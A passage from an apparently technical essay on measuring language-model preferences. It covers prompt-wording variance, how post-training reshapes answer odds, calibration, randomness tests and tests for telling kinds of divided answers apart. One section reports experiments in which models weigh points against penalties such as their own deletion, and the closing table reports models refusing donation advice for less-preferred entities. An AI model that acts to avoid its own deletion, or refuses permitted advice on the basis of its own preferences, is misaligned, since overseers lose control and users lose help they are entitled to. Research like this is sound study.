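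The last two columns are W and V in Miller's formula. For the second model, W is 0.17, the average of 0.09 (at 90%) and 0.25 (at 50%), and V is 0.2² = 0.04. W and V always add up to the total variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Sampling one wording many times, at any temperature, measures only the variation within that prompt. A researcher who asks the third model one question 1,000 times will get the same answer every time and might report an absolute preference, even though a different wording could produce an equally absolute preference for B. The model in the opening table that always picks the first option is an extreme case of the same problem, since its answer changes only when the order of the options does.

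Real models' answers can differ greatly between prompts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared five versions of an annotation prompt that were meant to be equivalent. The reported test result (F = 32.32 with 4 and 95 degrees of freedom) implies that about 58% of the variance in the annotations lay between versions. Replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference, but restructuring the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions.

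Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions about values. They asked each question ten times with one prompt, then once with each of 30 prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. For 42% of the usable combinations of model and question, the standard deviations across repeats and across prompts together exceeded the standard deviation between models. In those cases, a single reply is a poor basis for saying that one model is more traditional than another.

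The study may exaggerate the effect of wording for the open-weight models. They answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0, where a small shift in probability near a tie is enough to switch the answer from one option to another. The study probably underestimates sampling variation for the commercial models because it could not fully vary their random draws.

### Sampling across wordings

To cover both kinds of variation, a researcher can use several wordings, both orders and a few replies to each prompt. For example, 200 replies could be divided among ten wordings in two orders, with ten replies to each combination. Suppose the ten wordings are drawn at random from a large set, and the second model gives A 90% of the time on half of that set and 50% on the rest. Leaving position effects aside, the estimate of A's average share would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If all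 200 replies came from one wording, the standard error would be about 20 points. Standard errors need to be clustered by wording.

The alternative wordings have to be versions of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to share the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Averaging over such wordings reduces the error from any one of them, but not the effect of a temperature or scoring method that every prompt shares, so a researcher has to vary those separately and report how the results change. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a hypothesis test for comparing two groups of simulated respondents, meant to remain valid across equivalent wordings.

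Averaging also removes information that may matter. All three models in the table above get 70%, and so would a model that favours A strongly in news articles and B slightly in video scripts. The average also depends on the mix of contexts. If a model chooses A 90% of the time in essays and 30% in social media posts, a test with equal numbers of each gives 60%, while a test with four essays for every post gives 78%. Either figure describes how often a user will see A only if the test's mix matches that user's requests.

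The best remedy is to publish the counts for every combination of wording, order and context, along with the average. The third model's average of 70% doesn't describe its answers to any of the ten prompts. To predict its next answer, a reader needs to know which wording it will get.

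## How post-training shapes the answer distribution

Even if a model chooses blue over green in 80% of samples, whatever the wording, order or context, the cause could be either that "blue" appears more often in the texts it first learned from or that later training rewarded the answer.

A language model first learns to predict text. At each step, training applies a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If people continue a sentence with "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20% of the time, the average penalty is

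−0.8 log q(blue) − 0.2 log q(green)

The loss is lowest at q(blue) = 0.8, where it is 0.500. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.545. So a model trained only to predict text, known as a base model, tends to reproduce how often people write each answer. Some of the people who wrote "blue" may have liked the color, and others were probably describing the sky.

### The reward-and-habit formula

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies. They then ask people to compare pairs of replies and fit a reward model, which gives any reply a score, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to maximise

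average reward − β × KL(p, p_ref)

Here p is the model's distribution over replies and p_ref is its distribution before this last stage. KL(p, p_ref) is the sum over all replies y of p(y) log(p(y) / p_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this difference.

At the best possible p, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. Adding a little probability to reply y changes the total at a rate of

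r(y) − β(log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + 1)

where r(y) is its reward, so this rate must be the same for every reply. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. Rearranging gives

p(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two replies A and B, Z cancels:

log(p(A) / p(B)) = log(p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

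The log odds between two answers after post-training equal their log odds before it plus the reward difference divided by β. If the model favoured blue over green by 4 to 1 before post-training and both answers receive the same reward, blue stays at 80%. If green receives 0.2 more and β is 0.1, the odds of green rise by a factor of exp(2) = 7.39, from 0.25 to 1.85, and its probability rises to about 65%.

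| β | Share of green with equal rewards | Share of green with 0.2 more reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 20% | over 99.9% |

A weak KL penalty turns small reward differences into near-certainty. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate the effect when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, which they describe as a common value. If two replies were equally likely before training, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They also point out that if training gives every correct answer the same reward, as it often does in mathematics, the ideal solution keeps the original ratios between the probabilities of correct answers at any β.

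Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update, with p_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They note that without the KL penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the reply with the highest reward, even if other replies scored only slightly lower.

An answer's frequency mixes the two terms. A 65% share for green could come from a model that mostly wrote "blue" before this training and was then rewarded for "green", or from one that already wrote "green" 65% of the time and had no reward difference. A researcher who has the weights from before and after this training can separate the terms by subtracting the old log odds from the new. In the first case, the log odds of green go from −1.39 to 0.61, and the change of 2 is the reward difference divided by β. Rafailov and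 colleagues base their training method on the same rearrangement. Researchers outside the company can't do this subtraction for a closed model because they don't have the weights.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The reference model is usually a base model that has already been trained on example replies, so the "habit" in the formula includes whatever the developers put in those examples. The formula also applies to complete replies, so an answer can become more likely because raters liked the style of the replies it tends to appear in.

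The reward model only approximates what raters want, and raters disagree with one another. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

Actual training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and it may not head straight there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty merely opposes this push and needs careful tuning. Some training methods measure drift in the other direction, as KL(p_ref, p), sometimes by accident according to GX-Chen and colleagues. The ideal solution is then

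p(y) = β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.05, green would get 81% instead of 93%. Equal rewards still preserve the old ratio.

I would therefore use the formula to understand which way training pushes an answer, and not to calculate a reward from a published frequency.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Questions with correct answers give some evidence of how post-training changes a model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the questions where it gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right on about 70% of the questions.

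*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why text prediction should produce calibration. If a base model gave its leading answer 70% probability on a set of questions but was right on only 60% of them, it could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from that answer on those questions. This improvement is easy enough that training should produce it, as long as the model can predict its own answer distribution before it starts to write.

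One study tested calibration by sampling many replies to each question at T = 1 and having another model reduce each reply to a short answer. Across four model families, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when the prompt asked for a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned before answering.

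Earlier work had found the same effect of post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report among the evidence that post-training harms the calibration of base models. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human ratings looked very badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests.

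By the odds rule, a temperature of 2.5 turns a 99/1 split into 86/14. A single temperature worked across tests, which suggests that post-training had stretched most of the log odds by a similar factor and mostly kept their order. In effect, the model at T = 1 behaved like a calibrated model at T = 0.4. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

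Training on ratings may not be the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points out that researchers had tested post-trained models only in the chat format, so the format might be partly responsible. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also attributes overconfidence to scoring rules that give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Under such a rule, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, more than "I don't know", so training favours guessing.

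### Random numbers and coin flips as a control

A request for a random number has a known correct answer distribution and doesn't involve preferences. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

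When asked for a random number, the base models came closest to an even spread, though 7 was already their most common answer. The post-trained models favoured 7 much more strongly, and Meta's own version, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. The post-trained models' chi-squared distance from uniform was roughly ten times that of the base models, or more. People also pick 7 too often, so the bias probably began in human text and grew in post-training.

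When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the numbers came up more evenly overall, but the post-trained models avoided repeats, most often giving a list with none. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain no repeat only 0.15% of the time. They most often contain three repeats, as the base models' lists did. A model can therefore produce even totals through a process that is far from random. West and Potts cite a 2024 study of coin flips by Van Koevering and Kleinberg that also found a tendency to avoid repetition.

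Post-trained models were also easier to beat at games that reward unpredictability. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and countered its most likely move. In rock paper scissors, the score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place, and a perfectly random player would win about 86% of rounds.

| 70-billion-parameter model | Rock paper scissors, net score | Hide and seek, rounds won |
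|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tulu, trained on example replies only | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tulu, with preference training added | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Much of the damage in these games came with preference training. This fits *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which found that training on examples does not inherently narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, replies can even be too varied, in which case training on examples can reduce the variety to the target level.

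*Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), an older study, also found that training a model to follow instructions made its random numbers less uniform. Larger models did better in this study and worse in West and Potts's, but Renda and colleagues included up to ten example numbers in their prompts and West and Potts included none. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.5, still repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

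These results suggest a control for preference studies. If a model says "heads" 85 times in 100 when asked to flip a fair coin, that doesn't show that it wants heads. Likewise, choosing tea over coffee 85 times in 100 can't alone establish a preference for tea. A researcher could ask the model which drink it prefers in one prompt and ask it to pick one at random in another, using both orders of the options for each. If the model chooses tea 85% of the time in both cases, asking about preference has made no difference. If it chooses tea 85% of the time when asked for a preference but 55% when asked to pick at random, a general tendency to say "tea" can't explain the whole result. The gap still doesn't measure the preference exactly, because asking for a random choice can introduce other biases, such as favoring the number 7.

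### How similar are the replies to open questions?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence of narrow output in *Artificial Hivemind*. They studied more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and sampled 50 replies from each to 100 open-ended requests that real users might make. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely pairs of embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction.

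In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 replies to a prompt was above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. The replies were sampled at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9, so top-p truncation may explain part of the similarity.

For comparison, randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible replies to the same prompt share a topic and vocabulary. They found that pairs of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. In a version of the original experiment meant to increase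 variety, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Jiang and colleagues' most prominent example is a request for a metaphor about time, to which the replies seemed to fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues obtained replies from 43 of the original models and found the river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. In their own sample of 750 replies from 15 newer models, 81% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

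The models do use the river metaphor repeatedly, but it is ancient and very common among humans, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In terms of the formula, the 90% could come mostly from p_ref. Jiang and colleagues compare leading models with one another, not with their own base versions, so their similarity figures can't show how much post-training contributed.

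Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when the models are similar. If 20 models choose the same option, they may have learned from much the same text and the same kind of ratings, so a researcher shouldn't count them as 20 independent results.

### Typicality bias

One explanation for the narrowing is that raters prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias and writes the reward as

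r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

plus noise. Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and α is how much extra reward it gets for being typical, as measured by its probability under the base model. Putting this into the reward-and-habit formula gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two replies are equally good, only the first factor matters. With α equal to β, γ is 2, and the 4 to 1 odds in favor of blue become 16 to 1, so the model answers blue 94% of the time. The raters in this example think blue and green are equally good answers, but training on their ratings makes the model choose blue far more consistently than people do. Among equally good replies, this training has the same effect as sampling whole texts at a temperature of 1/γ.

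*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct. The more typical reply tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model used to measure typicality. But the more typical of two equally correct replies may also have been clearer, which would have given raters a good reason to prefer it. The estimates of α use average log probabilities per token, so they can't be plugged directly into the formula for γ.

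West and Potts found something similar with poems. People judged the base model's poems the most original in all four contests but never the most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A model trained on such ratings would learn to write pleasant, predictable poems.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes changing the prompt as a remedy. The researcher asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. When asked for one joke, a narrowed model will repeat the same stock joke in sample after sample because that is the most typical reply. The most typical reply to a request for five is a list of different jokes, so even a model that always gives its most typical reply will produce some variety.

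In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more. The benefit may not come from asking for probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for all the answers worked about as well or better. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage of a set of simple questions was 93% with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

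The main objection to measuring preferences with a requested list is that writing a list is a different task from answering the original question. A model that answers "dog" 99% of the time will still name five animals if the prompt asks for five. The list shows what else the model can produce, but the other four animals might almost never appear in answer to the original question. The percentages beside the animals are a stated distribution and have the weaknesses described earlier.

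Rewording a request for one answer raises a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality or an unexpected approach made replies more varied. With the two strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the replies they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, while the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. A user may well want this extra variety, but a researcher who asks a model for an unexpected favourite colour is no longer measuring its usual one.

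### Why a higher temperature restores little variety

If post-training leaves one answer with nearly all the probability, raising the temperature may seem the obvious way to bring the others back. But in the earlier example, where the leading token's logit was 18 points above those of 100,000 useless tokens, most of the probability went to the useless ones at T = 2. Adding one valid alternative, with a logit 7 points below the leading one, gives these shares:

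| Temperature | Leading answer | Valid alternative | All useless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 | 90.8% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| 1.5 | 61.6% | 0.6% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.2% | 92.3% |

The alternative's probability never reaches 1%, because almost all the probability the leading answer loses goes to useless tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this pattern in real models, and West and Potts found it when models generated random integers. West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller post-trained models until the next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but the integers were still less uniform. Much of the added randomness had gone to text that was not a valid answer.

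The loss of variety is worse in longer answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues study the case where the valid tokens rank first but their probabilities fall off steeply. They prove that if nearly all replies must be valid, each step with a choice of tokens at least halves the remaining variety. A three-digit random number can therefore have at most about an eighth of the ideal variety.

Filtering out invalid tokens helps when the researcher knows how many valid ones there are. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state. At each step, they kept only as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, and they raised the temperature. This produced an even spread of states with no invalid replies. The model had ranked the valid tokens above all others but given them very unequal probabilities. The method worked less well for random numbers, where some invalid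 tokens ranked above valid ones. A preference question with a fixed list of options is closer to the US state test, because a researcher who can read the token probabilities can ignore everything outside the list.

Changing the sampling temperature can't undo the effect of post-training. In the blue and green example, the base model chose green 20% of the time, and post-training raised this to 65%. A higher temperature brings the 65% closer to 50% but never below it, so no temperature recovers the original 20%.

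## What a divided set of answers says about preference

Suppose a model picks charity A over charity B in 60% of samples at T = 1, and the share stays at 60% in both orders and every wording. At least four processes could produce that split:

| Reading | How the split arises | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Weak preference | A's utility is 0.405 higher than B's, and noise often outweighs the gap | 1 / (1 + exp(−0.405)) = 60% |
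| Uncertainty | The model always picks the charity it judges more effective, and its reasoning favours A in 60% of replies | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60% |
| Mixture of characters | In 60% of replies the model writes as someone who always picks A, and in 40% as someone who always picks B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60% |
| Learned variety | 60% of people picked A in the texts the model learned from, and it reproduces that share | 60% |

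In 100 fresh conversations, each of the four processes would give A about 60 times, with a standard error of 4.9. More samples would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which process produced the answers. The processes give different results only when the researcher changes the prompt.

Reading a split as uncertainty requires one extra assumption. A model that was 60% confident in A, and always chose the option it was more confident in, would pick A every time. To produce a 60/40 split, its judgement has to vary from reply to reply, or it has to choose in proportion to its confidence. The readings can also overlap, since a model might reproduce the variety in a population by writing as different people.

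### Six tests

| Test | Weak preference | Uncertainty | Mixture of characters | Learned variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve B in small steps | A's share falls from the first step | A's share falls as more replies judge B better | A's share holds at 60%, then drops suddenly | A's share falls as it would among people |
| Say that A and B are equally effective | Still about 60/40 | The reason for the split disappears | Changes only if the characters care about effectiveness | Changes as people's answers would |
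| Fix the role | Still divided in most roles | Still divided | Nearly unanimous in each role | Matches the group named |
| Ask further questions in the same conversation | Answers mostly independent | Answers agree if they depend on the same fact | Answers fit one character | Answers go together as they do in people |
| Compare three options | No cycles, and the gaps add up | Usually no cycles | Cycles possible with three or more characters | Cycles possible |
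| Attach a cost to A | A small cost reverses the lead | Replies that judge A much better accept the cost | Firm supporters of A accept a large cost | Actions may not match the stated choice |

These are tendencies, and most of the tests can mislead if a researcher relies on one alone.

#### Improving one option

Suppose each improvement adds 0.2 to B's utility. In the mixture, suppose the character who picks A changes sides after eight improvements.

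| Improvements to B | Share of A, weak preference | Share of A, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 36% | 60% |
| 8 | 23% | 0% |

A weak preference would not easily explain a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. A smooth curve is less informative, because either a weak preference or a mix of characters with different switching points would produce one.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, ran a test of this kind on eight models. They told each model to maximise its points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deleting the model or cutting its computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version instead offered free time for choosing 2. The researchers took 50 samples at each of the 11 levels.

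The smoothest response was Gemini 2.5 Pro's to the threat of restricted capabilities. On the fitted curve, the model chose 3 about 70% of the time at severity 4, 53% at 5 and 35% at 6. A 60/40 split in that range looks like a near-balance between the points and the penalty. When the penalty was deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose 3 up to severity 4 and never from 5 upwards, so its answers were not divided at any level.

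Mikaelson and colleagues classed only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and outcome as coherent, and found no trade-off in 26. These figures probably understate how orderly the choices were. The study counted a model that always chose 3 as making no trade-off, although the model was doing exactly what the prompt asked. It also required a coherent curve to move in one direction throughout. With 50 samples per level, the standard error near an even split is 7 percentage points, so chance can easily put a dip in a smooth curve. GPT-4o's responses to deletion ranged from 0% to 100%, but the study classed them as weak because the curve was irregular.

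#### Adding facts and fixing the role

If a researcher tells the model that charity A saves twice as many lives and A's share of the answers jumps to 98%, the model may have been uncertain about the charities' effectiveness, or it may have had a weak preference that the large new advantage swayed. Telling the model that the charities are equally effective is a more useful test. If the split stays at 60/40, something other than doubt about effectiveness is dividing the answers.

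Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate beliefs from preferences by asking a model for both its choice and its probabilities for the unknown facts. They then fit the losses for each kind of error that best explain its choices. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of infection at 30% and still recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected loss, it must treat a missed infection as more than 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as a needless treatment. Another model might recommend treatment only because it puts the chance at 80%. The method's weakness is that the probability a model states may not be the one that drives its choice.

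Telling a model which role to play can create a firm view that had no part in the original split, so the result is easy to over-interpret. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the tasks that Gemma-3-27B chose. When they told it to play an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with its usual ones. That doesn't mean that some of its ordinary replies come from the evil character. Better evidence for a mixture of characters would be that ordinary replies differ in voice before stating a choice, and that the voice predicts the choice.

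*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) has a useful design for studying learned variety. It told ChatGPT-4o and a Qwen model about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one but which people treat differently. In one study, the evidence about people was deliberately uninformative. For example, it said that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, as anyone would at that exchange rate. A model that favours Tanas after reading this is probably imitating the description, since the description gives it no reason to value them more.

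#### Follow-up questions and third options

Suppose a second question also splits 60/40, and the same character would give the majority answer to both. If the answers are independent, 36% of conversations contain both majority answers, 16% contain both minority answers and 48% are mixed. If the answers come from two characters with firm preferences, 60% contain both majority answers, 40% contain both minority answers and none are mixed. A model that varies its answers for the sake of variety could produce more than 48% mixed pairs, much as models avoid repeats in lists of random numbers.

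However, the model reads its first answer before giving the second, and it may just be staying consistent with what it wrote. The second question should therefore be on a different subject. If the model recommends a vegetarian restaurant more often after choosing an animal charity, the first answer has affected more than the choice of charity.

Adding a third option allows a sharper test. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Under Luce's formula, the odds of A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A beats C 69% of the time. But if 60% of replies come from a character who ranks the options A, B, C and 40% come from one who ranks them in reverse, A beats C only 60% of the time. With 400 samples, these predictions are nearly four standard errors apart.

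Answers from three characters can even form a cycle. If the characters appear equally often and rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A cycle is therefore evidence against a single utility scale, but each character could still have consistent preferences.

### Clear and ambiguous moral choices

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of divided answers, tested 28 models on 687 clear scenarios, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. Each scenario appeared in six forms, which combined three question templates with two orders of the options. The study sampled each form at T = 1, five times for clear scenarios and ten times for ambiguous ones.

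Their main measure, action likelihood, is an action's probability in the answer distribution. They averaged it over the six forms and calculated the entropy of the average, which is 0 bits for a unanimous answer, 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 1 for an even split.

| Scenarios | Most models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Strongly favoured the common-sense action | Six of the smallest models were more divided |
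| Ambiguous | Divided | GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and five others averaged about 80/20 |

Scherrer and colleagues also measured whether a model's answers varied within each question form or between forms. In the clear scenarios, three small OpenAI models answered each form consistently but gave different answers to different forms. Small models from Google and BigScience gave divided answers even within a single form. Only this second pattern resembles the 60/40 split above, which stays the same when the wording and order change.

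GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely on the ambiguous scenarios, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that these preferences came from training on human ratings, but they didn't test versions of the models from before that training.

They describe high entropy as uncertainty, but entropy alone can't show this, because a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits under all four readings. They also assigned a 50/50 split whenever a model gave no valid answer to a form, so some of the apparent division may come from unusable replies.

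*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) repeated the survey and found that models' answers agreed much less across question types in the ambiguous scenarios than in the clear ones, so a firm answer to one version of an ambiguous dilemma is weak evidence of a moral preference. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) tested whether each model's choices were consistent with one another across many dilemmas. Of nearly 40 models, at least one from each major provider behaved as if it had approximately stable moral preferences. This is a better test for a weak preference because a model can give divided answers to one dilemma and still weigh values consistently across many.

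### What models say and what they do

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences by comparing models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that those choices were still hypothetical because they had no consequences.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave three Claude models choices with consequences in a virtual environment. They first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned towards AI and creativity.

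Each model then toured four rooms of letters and could move between them and read as it liked. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In one condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2, from a budget of 200. In another, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average share of letters that came from the favourite room, where equal interest in all four rooms would give 25%:

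| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the choice was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted on the interests they had stated, and Sonnet 3.7 did not. Rewards reversed Sonnet 4's choices. It then read an average of 4.6 letters of criticism per session and 2.5 on its favourite topics. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics than letters of criticism. Based on the results for individual sessions, Opus 4's drop from 42% to 33% is about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance, but Sonnet 4's drop from 55% to 28% is too large to be chance.

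The costs gave Opus 4 little reason to avoid the expensive room, though. Tagliabue and Dung gave the coins no use beyond paying for entry, and Opus 4 had at least 128 of its 200 left in every session with a recorded final balance, so it gained nothing by saving them. Agents could also earn coins by entering a room without reading anything, and some went in and out of the criticism room to do this.

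The shares shouldn't be read as choice frequencies either, because letters in one session are not independent samples. An agent that has read three letters about consciousness may switch topics for variety.

#### A stable score that moved with the format

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire about wellbeing, asking each item in a fresh conversation. Over 20 rounds at T = 0.7, Opus 4's total score averaged 177.7, with a standard deviation of 4.8. When the prompt also asked for the reply in a code block, the average rose to 204.0. Sampling only one of these prompts would have made the model's level of wellbeing look very stable.

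Tagliabue and Dung find the consistency within each prompt notable because the conversations shared no memory. Part of that consistency may arise because the model tends to choose middling answers. A model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" to every item would score 168, close to Opus 4's original average.

### What counts as a preference

Researchers also disagree about what it would take for any of these patterns to be a preference.

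#### A stable pattern of choice is enough

Buchanan and Foster treat a single forced-choice token as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another and take no position on whether models have experiences. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose.

The main argument for this definition is that it makes preferences measurable and useful for prediction. Models usually chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the two tasks required equally long output. This difference was larger in more capable models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite types of question was typically large enough to predict that the model would choose the favourite 97% of the time.

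The objection is that the definition is too broad. Always picking the first option is also a stable disposition to choose, and several of the 20 models had large position biases. Wang and colleagues remove these biases from their preference scores but leave them in when counting cycles, because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause.

A defender could require the pattern to depend on the content of the options, but then it matters which part of the content it depends on. Nearly all the models' favourite questions were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which resemble what models write about when given free time. A language model wrote the leisure questions, while Quora users wrote the others. The models also preferred well-written questions in general, so they may have favoured the leisure questions partly because they were more polished.

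#### A preference must guide action across situations

On a more demanding view, a preference should affect what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose. The strongest evidence that fitted utilities often fail this test comes from Zhou and Ackerman, who found that models wrote no better when a good entry would fund an outcome they ranked highly. Their writing was no better when it could save 1,000 lives than when the prompt put no outcome at stake. Turning on reasoning for the essay task didn't help either.

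In *do llms have desires*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, one reader suggested that post-training might have broken a link between preference and effort. That remains possible, because the study tested only post-trained models.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in games. It estimated preferences and decision noise from direct questions, then used them to predict choices in the final round, where no later moves could matter. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

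But preferences do seem to guide some behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five frontier models compare 72 entities in pairs, then tested whether the resulting rankings predicted what the models did in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference ranking |
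| Refusals to give that advice | More frequent for less-preferred entities in all five models |
| Accuracy on reading questions that would earn a donation | Slightly higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear effect in two |
| Performance on complex agent tasks | No effect found |

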